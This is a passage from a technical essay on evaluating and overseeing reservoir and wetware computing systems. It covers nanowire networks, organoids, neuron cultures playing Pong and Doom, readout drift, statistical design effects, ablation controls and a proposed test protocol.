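The penalty also makes the output less sensitive to drift. Suppose two electrodes carry almost the same signal, with a strength of 1. Without a penalty, the fit might give them weights of 1,000 and −999, which produce an output of 1. If the first signal then rises by 1%, the output jumps to 11. Ridge regression would give them weights of about 0.5 each, and the same rise would move the output only to about 1.005. An auditor who finds huge entries of opposite sign in R therefore has good reason to expect small drifts to cause large errors.

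Readouts are usually small. A culture with 128 recording channels and ten possible answers needs a readout of about 1,280 numbers, so an operator can keep every version, compare any two, and restore an old one immediately. Each number shows how much one channel counts for or against one answer, but an operator can't tell from R why a channel became active. Rager and Webster had this gap in mind when they wrote that embedding a nanowire network's unknown structure in an AI system is a major challenge for interpretability.

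### Forgetting the starting state

Suppose a tester gives a reservoir the same inputs on Monday, just after it has finished another job, and on Friday, after it has been idle. The results will agree only if the activity left over from before each test stops mattering. Herbert Jaeger stated this condition in 2001 and called it the echo state property. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) defines a network as having echo states if the sequence of inputs alone determines its state.

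To see when this holds, imagine two copies of a reservoir that receive the same inputs but start in different states. The hyperbolic tangent never widens the gap between two numbers. Therefore, after one step, the gap between the copies is at most λ times the old gap, where λ is the largest factor by which W can stretch any difference. After t steps, it is at most λᵗ times the original gap. If λ is below 1, the copies converge.

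How quickly the reservoir states converge depends heavily on λ. When λ is 0.9, 0.003% of the original difference remains after 100 steps. When λ is 0.99, 37% remains after 100 steps, and reaching 0.003% would take about 1,050. A tester should therefore run the reservoir on some standard input before scoring anything, and needs to know λ at least roughly to choose how long to run it.

*Frozen in Time* (2025) gives a similar bound, which it credits to Jaeger, but uses the spectral radius of W instead of its largest stretch. The spectral radius is the factor by which W enlarges or shrinks differences in the long run. Engineers like it because it is easy to set. However, it is a less cautious guide for testing, because a matrix with a small spectral radius can still enlarge a difference many times over before shrinking it.

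Fading memory is the corresponding condition for old inputs. *Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks* (2025) describes it informally as older inputs having exponentially diminishing influence on the present state. If two input histories match for long enough up to the present, the reservoir ends up in nearly the same state after both, whatever came earlier. An attacker therefore can't prime such a reservoir with a strange input and have it misbehave long afterwards. A trigger hidden in recent inputs could still work, and the test may not have included it.

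Physical reservoirs are also noisy, so repeated tests never agree exactly. If noise disturbs the state by at most δ at each step, the disturbances add up to at most δ/(1 − λ), because each one shrinks by a factor of λ at every later step. That is 10δ at λ = 0.9 and 100δ at λ = 0.99. A reservoir that forgets quickly is therefore more repeatable as well as faster to test.

However, a reservoir can't use an input it has forgotten. At λ = 0.9, at most about 0.5% of an input's effect remains after 50 steps. An engineer whose task depends on events that far back will want λ closer to 1, but tests will then take longer to prepare and give less repeatable results.

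### When the reservoir itself changes

The argument above assumes that both copies have the same W and that W does not change between tests. On hardware that changes as it runs, either assumption can fail, and the consequences depend on why W changes.

Suppose first that W changes for reasons unrelated to the reservoir's activity, such as ageing or temperature. Two copies that age identically still converge, so the starting activity still doesn't matter. But the reservoir responds differently on Friday than it did on Monday, because W has changed. If the change in W alters each step by at most δ, the total effect is again at most δ/(1 − λ). So slow ageing is a fairly mild problem in a reservoir that forgets quickly, and an engineer can refit R from time to time.

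With plasticity, the reservoir's past activity changes W, so W becomes part of the starting state. Two copies with identical activity but different connections store different histories, and they will converge only if the plasticity brings their connections together. Some learning rules do this, which helps determine how long a test result stays valid. But anything a substrate stores for a month is a difference that has lasted a month, so a substrate with lasting memory cannot also forget its starting state.

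Changes in a reservoir need not interfere with testing if they fade before the next trial. In *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network*, Atwi, Roux and colleagues (2026) modelled synapses that weaken with use and recover with a time constant of half a second. After five idle seconds, less than 0.01% of the weakening remains. A tester who waits that long between trials can therefore treat a reservoir with such synapses as fixed, even though it changes constantly as it runs.

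Living neurons change on both short and long timescales. Yaron and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which cultures held information about recent inputs for several seconds. In *Neuro-Inspired Visual Pattern Recognition via Biological Reservoir Computing* (2026), Ciampi, Iannello and colleagues left ten seconds between stimuli so that their culture's activity could return to baseline. This pause is a sensible way to clear activity, but it can't clear the "hidden memory" held in synapses, which persists when a culture is silent.

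### Nanowire reservoirs

The junctions in a nanowire network change in strength as current passes through them, so even the simplest use of the network departs from the standard equations. Xu, Gottwald and Kuncic (2025) call this "dynamic" reservoir computing in *Dynamic Reservoir Computing with Physical Neuromorphic Networks*. When they applied a four-second pulse to a simulated network of 100 wires, well-conducting paths formed between the input and the ground. The paths gradually faded after the pulse ended, as a tester would hope.

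The same simulations suggest that the changes are part of the computation. Xu and colleagues used networks of 500 wires to forecast the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions are chaotic. They measured success in Lyapunov times, each roughly the time a small error takes to grow 2.7-fold.

| Junctions in the network | Share of junctions with enough voltage to change | Length of accurate forecast, in Lyapunov times |
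|---|---|---|
| 2,119 | About 80% | 4.9 |
| 9,905 | 65–77% | 6.3 |
| 123,671 | About 15% | 0.7 |

The network that changed least failed at the task, but it had by far the most junctions, which made its signals nearly identical. These forecasts are also the best of 1,000 random tries. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of change, but it gives no reason to think that an engineer could stop the junctions from changing without losing performance.

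In *Online dynamical learning and sequence memory with neuromorphic nanowire networks*, Zhu, Lilak and colleagues (2023) used a physical nanowire network to classify images of handwritten digits. They turned the images into streams of voltage pulses, one millisecond per pixel, and sent them into one of 16 electrodes. Five other electrodes supplied signals to a readout on an ordinary computer. After 50,000 training images, the system classified 93.4% of new digits correctly. Zhu and colleagues report that Milano and colleagues reached 90.4% in 2022 with a simulated nanowire network.

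We can learn little from these figures about what the wires contribute, because a linear classifier that works directly on the pixels typically gets about 92%. In a more informative second experiment, Zhu and colleagues fed the network sequences of digits and had a readout reconstruct an earlier digit from the network's conductance during later ones. The reconstructions got worse when the researchers replaced the conductance with signals that carried no memory, so the wires did store something about earlier inputs.

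The order of the inputs may therefore change a test's results. The same digit produced different electrical behaviour depending on which digits came before it, and some filaments hadn't fully decayed by the time a digit appeared again. The tester should either vary the order of the digits or leave longer gaps between them.

Zhu and colleagues also compared two ways of fitting the readout. The usual way is to fit R after collecting all the recordings, which gave 91.4% with the same five electrodes. Their "online" method updates R after every image. Most of its advantage seems to come from an extra error-correction step, since the two methods performed about equally well without it. They also favoured online fitting because engineers have to retrain a readout when the signals from the reservoir shift.

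A readout that keeps updating in service could follow a drifting network, but it would no longer be the version that was tested. With five electrodes it has 39,200 entries, so an operator could at least log every version. The method would also need adjusting to follow drift well, because it gives every image equal weight. After 50,000 images, a new one hardly changes R, however much the network has changed.

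An overseer also needs to know where the readout is stored. In the 2022 work, Milano and colleagues mapped the network's signals to an array of resistive memory, and Zhu and colleagues suggest using a grid of ordinary resistors to make the whole system analogue. This would save energy, but a readout stored in resistive memory drifts like any other weight stored there, so the operator loses the one part of the system that was easy to freeze.

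It is still an open question whether the effect of a nanowire network's starting state fades, and the answer may depend on the voltage. Milano, Michieletti and colleagues (2025), in *Self-organizing neuromorphic nanowire networks as stochastic dynamical systems*, model the behaviour as an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, in which a quantity is pulled back towards a resting level while random fluctuations push it away. The effect of the starting state decays exponentially, but the fluctuations leave some uncertainty however long a tester waits. If this model is right, a tester can average over repeated runs and trust the result.

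Baccetti, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Ergodicity, lack thereof, and the performance of reservoir computing with memristive networks*, describe simulated networks that have two stable states at some voltages. A network's past partly determines which state it occupies. An Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process can't represent this because it has only one resting level for a given input. The reservoirs performed better when tuned to the edge between the two states, so a developer who tunes for accuracy may end up where repeated tests are least likely to agree. A tester can check for this by driving the device into two very different starting states, giving it the same inputs after each, and seeing whether the responses converge.

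### Brainoware

Cai and colleagues published the best-known organoid reservoir, Brainoware, in 2023. They grew brain organoids on a dense array of electrodes, delivered sounds as patterns of electrical pulses, and recorded how fast the neurons fired in response. The readout was a logistic regression, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the signals.

In the speech task, the system told speakers apart by a single vowel sound, which is narrower than the task's name suggests (Popular Science, *A ‘brain organoid’ biochip displayed serious voice recognition and math skills*). It was right 78% of the time, and *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing* gives a margin of 5.2 percentage points either way. In a second task, predicting the values of a chaotic equation, its regression score was 0.82, where 1 would be perfect.

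*Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms* reports that accuracy on the speech task rose from about 51% to 78% with training, and that the organoid's functional connections were remodelled along the way. These results alone don't show that the tissue learned, because the connections might have changed without improving accuracy. Cai and colleagues tested whether the changes mattered by giving organoids a drug that blocks synaptic plasticity. Those organoids did not improve with training, which suggests that the improvement depended on changes in the tissue.

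If so, Brainoware isn't a reservoir in the strict sense, and its readout contains only part of what the system learned. If an operator saves the readout on the first day, trains the organoid for several more days, and then restores the saved readout, it will receive signals from a changed organoid. Nobody has tested that combination, and it may perform worse than the system did before or after the extra training. An auditor who inspected only the readout would also miss whatever had produced the improvement.

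Brainoware's skill, recognising a speaker from one vowel sound, is harmless. But "only the readout is trained" describes what the engineers adjusted, and an overseer has to find out separately whether anything else learned. The drug control is a good way to do that for tissue. For a device that can't tolerate such an intervention, a rougher check is to refit the readout from scratch at regular intervals on the same examples. If accuracy keeps rising, the reservoir is probably changing in a way that matters.

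### How long a fixed readout lasts on living cells

The most thorough measurements come from Kim, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Computing with Living Neurons*. They grew motor neurons from mouse stem cells modified to respond to blue light, and placed them on arrays of 128 electrodes. The cultures had to distinguish ten patterns of light, each with a different number of flashes in just under a second. The researchers showed a culture 3,600 labelled patterns over an hour and fitted a readout by ridge regression. They then kept the readout fixed and tested the culture for 12 hours, with 180 patterns every 15 minutes.

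Identically prepared cultures behaved quite differently, so Kim and colleagues sorted them into four types by their spontaneous activity. The best type, 44% of the samples, averaged about 80% accuracy early on, and the best individual cultures reached nearly 95%. Guessing would give 10%. Accuracy held up for one to two hours after training and then fell markedly in every type.

If the culture's responses to the ten patterns had shifted but stayed distinct, a new readout could tell them apart again. Recalibrating a brain implant relies on this. But when Kim and colleagues plotted the culture's activity in three dimensions, the responses were well separated at about two hours and formed overlapping clusters by about four. If the responses have really merged, refitting the readout won't help, because the recordings no longer contain the information needed to distinguish them. The full recordings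 have 128 dimensions, though, so the responses may still be partly separated in ways that a three-dimensional plot can't show.

It is also unclear whether plasticity caused the decline. Kim and colleagues say the physiological cause is unknown and probably involves several factors. Another possible cause is that cells became tired or damaged and responded more weakly, since each culture received more than 8,000 test patterns over 12 hours. The cause matters less than the timing of the decline to an operator who only wants to know when to stop trusting the readout.

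Gentler stimulation may allow a readout to last longer. Ciampi and colleagues stimulated cortical neurons once every ten seconds and tested a readout from the first day on the following two days. It became less accurate but still did better than chance. *From Neural Activity to Computation* (2025) describes a similar loss of accuracy across days in three cultures that classified digit-like shapes, and attributes it to spontaneous activity and plasticity. These results don't contradict the steep decline over a few hours, because a readout can do better than chance and still be too inaccurate for a task such as fraud detection.

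Taken at face value, Kim and colleagues' timings imply that the device spends a third of its time in training, since each readout takes an hour to train and works for about two hours. Each new readout must also be tested, and the culture keeps changing during the test.

Kim and colleagues propose two improvements, one of which, chaos control, uses weak, regular pulses of light to steady the culture's activity. They report gains of around 300% in both accuracy and useful life compared with ordinary reservoir computing. The accuracy figure can't refer to the best cultures soon after training, because their 80% accuracy leaves no room for such a gain, but it could describe an average that includes weaker cultures and later hours. Evaluators have to test the light as part of the system, since a readout fitted to steadied activity may fail if somebody turns the pulses off.

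The other proposal, "knowledge transplant", moves a readout from an experienced culture to a new one. It compares the overall shape of the two cultures' activity and calculates a transformation that aligns them, so the old readout can interpret the new culture. This cut the new culture's training time by 80%, to a few minutes, and improved its performance. It is a partial exception to Hinton's mortal computation, because some of what one culture's readout learned outlives that culture. But it transfers only the readout, so anything stored in the first culture's synapses is still lost, and the new pairing needs testing as a new system.

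### The price of leaving the substrate untrained

Restricting learning to the readout can also greatly reduce performance. Atwi and colleagues simulated a network of 512 spiking neurons, modelled on a three-dimensional culture, and trained it in several ways to control a simulated humanoid robot by imitating an expert program. When they froze the internal connections and trained only a linear readout, the robot stayed upright in about 44% of trials. When a learning rule called e-prop also adjusted the internal connections, the robot stayed upright in every trial. In e-prop, which is designed to be biologically plausible, each synapse keeps a fading record of its recent activity and combines it with an error signal sent to each neuron.

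Internal learning didn't always help. A rule closer to what biologists believe happens in the brain, in which a single reward signal strengthens or weakens recently active synapses, cut survival to about 11%. The e-prop network succeeded in simulation, but the real robot walked for three to nine seconds under it and fell in every trial.

Still, the gap between 44% and 100% shows why a developer might give up the reservoir design even if an overseer prefers it. Some hardware avoids this conflict. A digital chip such as Loihi 2 can learn in all its connections and then stop, and evaluators can test the frozen result. A reservoir is most useful for oversight on hardware where learning can't be turned off, but that hardware is also the least likely to behave as a fixed reservoir.

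### Learning only between hardware generations

In *Physical Foundation Models*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose almost the opposite design. A foundation model is a large network, such as the one behind a chatbot, that can do many tasks with little or no retraining. Wright and colleagues argue that because one set of weights serves so many purposes, manufacturers could build the weights permanently into the hardware and release a new device about once a year. Whereas a reservoir computer trains only its readout, this design stores nearly everything the system has learned in the substrate, which is supposed never to change.

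The start-up Taalas has made a simple version of this, a chip with the eight-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 8B wired into it. Wright and colleagues report that the chip runs the model roughly ten times faster than a GPU and uses about a tenth of the power. They want to go much further and let the physics of a material carry out the whole computation. In their main example, light passes through a glass rod whose internal structure encodes the weights. They estimate that a rod a metre long and a millimetre across could hold a trillion parameters and use about 100 microjoules each time it ran the model, compared with about one joule for conventional hardware. Nobody has built such a rod, and Wright and colleagues describe their calculations as back-of-the-envelope.

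They argue that such systems "might be easier to regulate" because they would be largely incapable of learning during their lifetimes. A company could record surprising events from devices in use, have people choose which events to train on, and test the next generation before manufacturing it. Learning would happen at known times, in a place where people could supervise it. Individual devices also couldn't pool what they learned, as copies of a digital model can. Because most of the model is fixed at the factory, an attacker would find it hard to alter.

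Much of this is convincing, and it addresses the main difficulty with hardware that learns, which is that learning has no definite end after which to test. But Wright and colleagues, who describe themselves as applied physicists and far from experts in AI safety, acknowledge drawbacks. Analogue devices would differ slightly from one another when new, and radiation and temperature changes would damage them over time. Each would therefore need regular checks, as cars do, but nobody yet knows which symptoms to look for. If evaluators found a dangerous fault, the manufacturer couldn't simply send out corrected weights and might have to replace every device, including those working in homes and robots without a network connection.

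A digital chip with fixed weights avoids some of these problems. Every working copy of the Taalas design should contain the same weights, so evaluators could test one and apply the results to the rest. A faulty model would still be hard to correct, but it wouldn't slowly turn into a different one. For an overseer, most of the benefit comes from making the weights permanent, and moving to analogue physics loses some of that benefit but saves energy.

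Parts of the system would still be adjustable, because Wright and colleagues expect to surround the hardware with small programmable networks that compensate for flaws in each device or adapt it to a task. These networks would need the same version control as a reservoir's readout. Wright and colleagues also suggest that models too large to train in simulation might use hardware whose parameters change through its own internal dynamics. Such hardware would again learn during use, bringing back the problem that their proposal for regulation was meant to avoid.

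## Testing a system that learns during the test

An evaluator can ask a language model the same question a thousand times without changing its weights, but stimulating a neural culture can change how it responds the next time. Yaron and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment in which cultures came to respond more weakly to frequent stimuli and more strongly to rare ones. A tester who repeats a probe to get a reliable average may therefore change the response they are trying to measure.

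Cultures also differ, so a result from one dish may not hold for the next. All of these systems include ordinary software, which turns the task into electrical pulses and the cells' activity into actions. If that software learns too, the system's performance alone doesn't show whether the cells have learned. Much of what we know about handling these problems comes from experiments in which neurons play simple games.

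### How DishBrain played Pong

In Cortical Labs' DishBrain system, a flat culture of neurons played a simplified Pong. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues used cortical neurons, some from mouse embryos and some grown from human stem cells (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022). Eight electrodes signaled the ball's position to the culture. The choice of electrode indicated where the ball was relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate rose from 4 per second when the ball was at the far wall to 40 when it reached the paddle's side.

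The software moved the paddle by counting spikes every 10 milliseconds in two sets of electrodes outside the sensory area. More spikes in one set moved the paddle up, and more in the other moved it down. A culture that was naturally more active on one side would have driven the paddle into a corner, so the software rescaled each set's count towards a common target. The software had no trained weights, so it couldn't learn the game itself.

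When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes pulsed together at 100 Hz for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of pulses at random places and times, at twice the voltage, and then a new ball moving in a random direction. This feedback was based on the free energy principle, a theory of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, a co-author of the paper. According to this theory, living systems act to make their sensory input less surprising. If neurons do this, a culture should learn to hit the ball to avoid the random pulses.

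The main experiment had 239 sessions with playing cultures and 160 control sessions. In some control sessions, the chip held culture medium but no cells. In others, living cultures moved the paddle but received no information about the ball. In still others, random noise moved the paddle in a simulation. Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of each session with the following fifteen. Only the playing cultures kept the ball in play for longer as time went on.

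The result depended heavily on the length of the test. In the first five minutes, the human cells did worse than the empty chips and the random noise. In the next fifteen, they did better than every control. If the test had stopped after five minutes, the researchers would have concluded that human neurons can't play Pong, when the full twenty minutes showed that they can, a little. Because the cells started below chance, part of their improvement was a recovery to that level.

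### What the controls could and couldn't show

The empty chips helped Kagan and colleagues find an error in how their software counted spikes. A pulse leaves an electrical trace on nearby electrodes, which software can mistake for a spike. In a pilot study, an algorithm chose among several ways of assigning electrodes to "up" and "down", favouring those that scored well. No assignment should have had an advantage on a chip without cells, but the algorithm's choices led the researchers to suspect that the software was counting traces of pulses as spikes. Further checks supported this. Without an empty chip for comparison, they could have mistaken the error for skill. They changed the software to ignore movement signals whenever it sent a pulse.

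In another 486 sessions, the researchers varied the feedback. Some cultures received the usual pulses, others received silence instead, and a third group received no feedback, with the ball bouncing off the wall behind the paddle. Only the cultures that received the usual pulses improved over a session.

This suggests that the feedback mattered. But as Kagan and colleagues acknowledge, the groups also received different amounts and patterns of stimulation. Stimulation alone can change a culture. A yoked control would separate the effects of feedback and stimulation. The experimenter records every pulse that one culture receives while playing, then delivers the same pulses to a second culture whose activity has no effect on them. If the second culture's scores improve just as much, the link between action and feedback wasn't responsible. Kagan and colleagues suggest studying stimulation decoupled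 from the game in future work.

They also found that functional plasticity, measured by how far the centre of a culture's activity moved from its resting position, was higher during play than at rest. Pulses at eight fixed electrodes will move the centre of activity while they last, whether or not any connection changes, so this result does not prove that the test rewired the cells. A better measurement would compare resting activity before and after the game.

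Cultures showed no robust learning from one day to the next and seemed to relearn the game in each session. A session could still harm them, however. In early trials, cells did not survive tests longer than an hour and a half, probably because the dish warmed up and its fluid evaporated.

### Small effects and a large claim

Brain-cell cultures that learned to play Pong were still bad at it. Cognitive Wonderland's *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?* reports that the average rally rose from 0.7–0.9 hits to 1.0–1.1. Trained cultures missed the opening ball 48–50% of the time, compared with about 50–55% for controls. A program that simply moved towards the ball would do far better.

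The paper nevertheless concluded that its neurons "display intelligent and sentient behavior". Thirty researchers challenged that claim in a letter, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), and defended the hostile reaction of many scientists as legitimate. In their reply, *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) said that they had used "sentience" in a technical sense, which the original paper defines as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They accepted that they had left out some earlier work and proposed that future papers include glossaries.

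The critics have the stronger argument about the word "sentience". Most readers take it to mean the ability to feel, and nothing in a game of Pong tests for that. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022) gave a more sober description: "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses". But a badly chosen word doesn't make the measured improvement false. Whether the results show that the cells learned at all depends on the statistics, particularly on how many independent tests the sessions amount to.

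### Counting cultures instead of sessions

Two sessions with the same culture usually have more in common than two sessions with different cultures, so a repeat session adds less information than a session with a new culture would. Statisticians express the similarity as a within-culture correlation, ρ, which is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from differences between cultures. If each culture has m sessions, the design effect is:

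D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the total number of sessions by D gives the number of independent sessions that would be equally informative.

Suppose a laboratory tests 10 cultures for 50 sessions each, and ρ is 0.3. Then D = 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 500 sessions are worth about 32 independent ones. The uncertainty in the average score is about four times as large as it would be for 500 independent sessions.

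More sessions with the same 10 cultures would hardly help. However many were run, they would be equivalent to at most 10/0.3, or about 33, independent sessions. The same 500 sessions spread over 100 cultures would be equivalent to about 227.

This matters even more when the evaluator is looking for a rare failure. If 500 independent tests produce no failures, a common rule of thumb puts the true failure rate below 3/500, or 0.6%, with 95% confidence. For 32 independent tests, the limit is about 9%. If the dangerous behaviour occurs only in an unusual culture that isn't among the 10, running more sessions on those 10 won't reveal it.

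DishBrain's 138 sessions with human cells came from only 11 cultures, and its 101 sessions with mouse cells came from 9. The reported p-value for the human cells, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, matches a test that treats all 138 sessions as independent. The test statistic was 10.4 for the human cells and 6.2 for the mouse cells, and values above about 2 normally count as significant. If the correlation between sessions from the same culture (ρ) were 0.3, the corrected values would be about 4.9 and 3.0.

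The real ρ for improvement within a session is unknown, so these corrections are rough. Still, the learning effect would remain even if the correlation were fairly strong. The effect is small but probably real, although Kagan and colleagues didn't randomise the experiments or blind the experimenters to the conditions, which leaves room for other biases.

### A navigation task with 26 cultures

The grid-navigation experiment that Zhou and colleagues published in May 2026 is much larger. The software reduces the agent's surroundings to one of three values, depending on whether the smell of food is strongest to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind. It sends this value as a pulse rate to a patch of electrodes in the centre of the chip. Three outer regions stand for moving forward, turning left and turning right, and the region whose activity rises most above its baseline determines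 the move. The chip receives regular bursts of pulses after a rewarded move and random ones after any other move.

All of this software stays fixed during a trial, so if play improves, the change is most likely in the cells. This makes the experiment much easier to interpret than one that includes trained software.

Zhou and colleagues compared the cultures with a deep Q-network (DQN), a small artificial neural network that learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring. They tried about 9,500 configurations of the DQN and gave it the same number of moves as the cultures. The cultures scored 1.18 times as much as the best-configured DQN in one continuous episode of 150 moves, and 1.25 times as much in five episodes of 30 moves. The DQN needed at least four times as many episodes to match the cultures' five-episode result.

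This shows that the cultures did better than one particular algorithm after very little experience. With up to 1,000 episodes, the DQN reached about 75% of the maximum score. Zhou and colleagues left out simpler methods, arguing that they don't capture complex learning. But with three signals and three actions, a table of nine numbers could hold everything needed for this task, and a program that filled in such a table might well have learned faster than either the cultures or the DQN.

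The cultures also scored 3.6 and 5.6 times as much as a baseline that replayed recordings of spontaneous activity. A recording can't respond to the smell of food, so a culture that happened to respond usefully from the start could beat the baseline without learning anything, and the evidence for learning has to come from improvement over time.

### Choosing and scoring on the same trials

Zhou and colleagues screened their 1,296 combinations of settings on 16 cultures and shortlisted 64. They then tried the shortlist on 10 other cultures, which is good practice. But they appear to have used the results of these later trials to choose the final 12 settings, and the headline scores come from the same trials.

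Reporting the best results inflates the scores, even if nobody is dishonest. Suppose all 64 settings were equally good, and chance spread their scores with a standard deviation of 15% of the average. The best 12 would then score about 21% above the true average, which is roughly the reported lead over the DQN. The researchers also selected the DQN's settings, so some of the inflation cancels out, and how much depends on which system's scores are noisier.

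The same problem affects the evidence for learning. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement, meaning how often the culture's move matched the correct response to the smell. Guessing would give 33% agreement.

| Runs in the five-episode task | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Episode 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1% | 39% | 33% | 36% | 39% | 53% |
| Best 10% | 35% | 35% | 36% | 38% | 42% |
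| Worst 1% | 21% | 19% | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Best 1%, with actions reassigned to other regions | 32% | 33% | 33% | 32% | 29% |
| No cells | 7% | 10% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

The best 1% make nearly all their improvement in the final episode. The best 10% improve more steadily, but by less. The worst 1% get worse, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as cells adapting in a way that doesn't suit the task.

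Selection could also produce this pattern. If agreement drifts at random from one episode to the next, runs that drift upwards will tend to end up among the best, and runs that drift downwards will tend to end up among the worst. Averaging over all the runs would help to distinguish learning from selection.

The control with reassigned actions can't settle the matter, because its result follows from arithmetic. There are six ways to assign three actions to three regions, and any given response is correct under exactly two of them. The six agreement rates must therefore add up to 200%. If the true assignment gives 53%, the other five must average (200 − 53)/5, or 29%, which is the figure in the table. Any recording with 53% agreement would give the same result, including one that reached 53% by luck.

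The control without cells is more useful. It shows that the chip and software can't solve the task alone, and makes a leak like DishBrain's an unlikely explanation.

Zhou and colleagues also report that learning reappeared when they applied the chosen settings to different cultures in different sessions, but they give no separate scores for a final confirmation. Those scores would be the most valuable addition. Without them, the experiment is good evidence that a few settings work much better than most, but weaker evidence for the size of the gains. Each group in the second stage also had only five cultures. At a ρ of 0.3, five cultures provide the equivalent of at most about 17 independent tests, however many trials each one runs.

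### Whether rest helps

The cultures did better in five short episodes, with two minutes' rest between them, than in one long episode with the same number of moves. Rest might give the cells time to recover or to consolidate what they have learned. If so, a tester who leaves longer gaps to get cleaner measurements might also improve the system's performance.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rest, however, because the two schedules used different cultures. Each short episode also restarted the agent, which gave it another chance if it was stuck in a corner, and repeated the same sequence of food positions. To test rest itself, an experimenter could give the same cultures both schedules in random order and restart the agent equally often in each, changing only the length of the pause.

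Zhou and colleagues point out that the pause between trials was also two minutes, so the effects of one set of stimulation settings could have carried over into the next trial. Varying the order keeps this carryover from consistently favouring one set, but doesn't remove it.

### What the software contributed to Doom

The Doom demonstration has no accompanying paper. Cortical Labs released a video, and the independent researcher Sean Cole published the code. In the video, the neurons' character wandered, fired clumsily and died often, according to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*. An evaluator should treat the demonstration as an announcement, though its code is unusually open.

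Unlike DishBrain and the navigation task, the DOOM project uses trained software for both the cells' input and their output. Its documentation, DOOM Neuron, describes an encoder that learns which pulses to send and a decoder that turns the resulting spikes into actions. Both are trained with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The encoder sends its commands through eight channels, and the decoder reads seven groups of electrodes for actions such as moving, turning and attacking. Cognitive Wonderland compares the cells to a bad game controller with eight buttons for the algorithm to press, where the cells unreliably turn each press into one of seven actions.

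*The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (Buntz, 2026) quotes a warning in the project's notes that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it learns to choose actions by itself. Cole therefore built in ablations, which are tests that remove or replace one part of a system to see what it contributes. One replaces the spikes with zeros and another replaces them with random values. Cole reports in *doom-neuron* that neither version learned at all. The video also used a decoder that could only add up weighted spike counts, with no constant term that might favour an action when there are no spikes.

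These are sensible precautions, and they make it unlikely that the decoder was playing alone, but the encoder could still have been choosing the actions. It receives the state of the game, so it could work out a good action and then find pulses that make the cells produce it. Zeros or random values would break that link, and learning would stop even if the cells were only relaying the encoder's choice. For the same reason, Chong's remark that the system stopped playing without the neurons doesn't show that they did more than relay it.

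Buntz (2026) unintentionally provides evidence for this explanation in *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*. Buntz ran Cole's code without living cells, so the normal signal must have come from software. In 451 episodes on a data-centre GPU, the system passed a modest score threshold 27% of the time with its normal signal, 7% with random values and 8% with zeros. Buntz concludes that the system isn't simply a software policy in disguise, and the decoder does use its input. But an entirely artificial system produced the same gap between normal and ablated signals that people might otherwise attribute to neurons.

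Results also varied greatly between the 15 random seeds, which play the same statistical role here as cultures, so the percentages are less certain than they would be with 451 independent episodes.

Cole's better argument against the encoder explanation is that rewards still went up when the team froze the encoder's weights. If the decoder was frozen too, the improvement must have come from something else, most likely the cells. Cole gives no figures, and the published answer mentions freezing only the encoder.

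The table lists ablations that would help settle the question. In each comparison, testers should retrain the software from scratch with the altered signal, since a decoder trained on real spikes may fail on artificial ones merely because they are unfamiliar.

| What the testers change | Result that points to the software | Result that points to the cells |
|---|---|---|
| Replace all spikes with zeros | Play is just as good | Play gets worse, though the cells may only be relaying a signal |
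| Substitute random spikes at the same average rate | Play is just as good | Play gets worse, with the same reservation |
| Shuffle real spikes between moments or electrodes | Play is just as good, so only the overall level of activity matters | Play gets worse, so timing or location matters |
| Replace the culture with a fixed model of its responses on the first day | The system learns just as well | The system learns less, so later changes in the cells probably help |
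| Connect the encoder directly to the game controls | Play is as good or better | Play gets worse, so the cells contribute something the encoder lacks |
| Freeze both encoder and decoder, and continue playing | Improvement stops | Improvement continues |

The fixed model is the most informative substitute because it can relay signals as the culture does but cannot learn. The direct connection tests whether the cells are worth having, which is a more practical question. Cognitive Wonderland suggests that the algorithm would probably play better without them, and reports finding no sign that anyone has tried it.

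The same questions apply to other demonstrations, and a video can't answer them. A robot dog usually has its own software for balance and walking, so testers can't judge the neurons by its gait. They should score only the decisions that the cells make, such as which way to turn, and then replace the culture with a fixed model of it. For HIVE, a system of 15 units, they should also disconnect one unit at a time, in case most of the performance comes from one good culture. If the units act together on a single task, the test covers one system, and adjusting for the design effect can't turn it into 15 separate tests.

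Attribution may get harder as the technology improves. Barros, López Bernal and Scherer (2026), in *Biological-Hybrid Intelligence*, propose systems in which cells and AI continuously adapt to each other and may exchange tasks while running. They acknowledge that it is difficult to explain improvements or assign responsibility for behaviour without a framework for dividing the work, so they propose a coordinating layer that explicitly tracks which part performs which computation. That would help, but a log of assigned tasks isn't proof of which part did the work. Somebody would still have to run the ablations, and the results would apply only to the division of labour at the time.

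### A test protocol

Schottlender and colleagues note that this field lacks well-defined benchmarking methods and that performance measures vary between experiments. The following procedure is based on the strengths and omissions of the experiments above.

1. Write down the claim, the score, the length of a session and the minutes that will count before testing starts. DishBrain's human cells would have failed or passed depending on the last of these.

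2. Decide how many cultures the test needs, using the design effect and a cautious guess at ρ. Include several production batches if the finished product will come from more than one.

3. Assign cultures to conditions at random, and have somebody who doesn't know the conditions do the scoring.

4. Include a chip without cells, a culture that receives no stimulation and a yoked culture that receives another culture's pulses. If any software in the loop has trained weights, add the substitutes in the table above.

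5. Choose settings on one set of cultures. Then fix them, run them on fresh cultures that took no part in the choice, and report every result, including cultures that failed or died.

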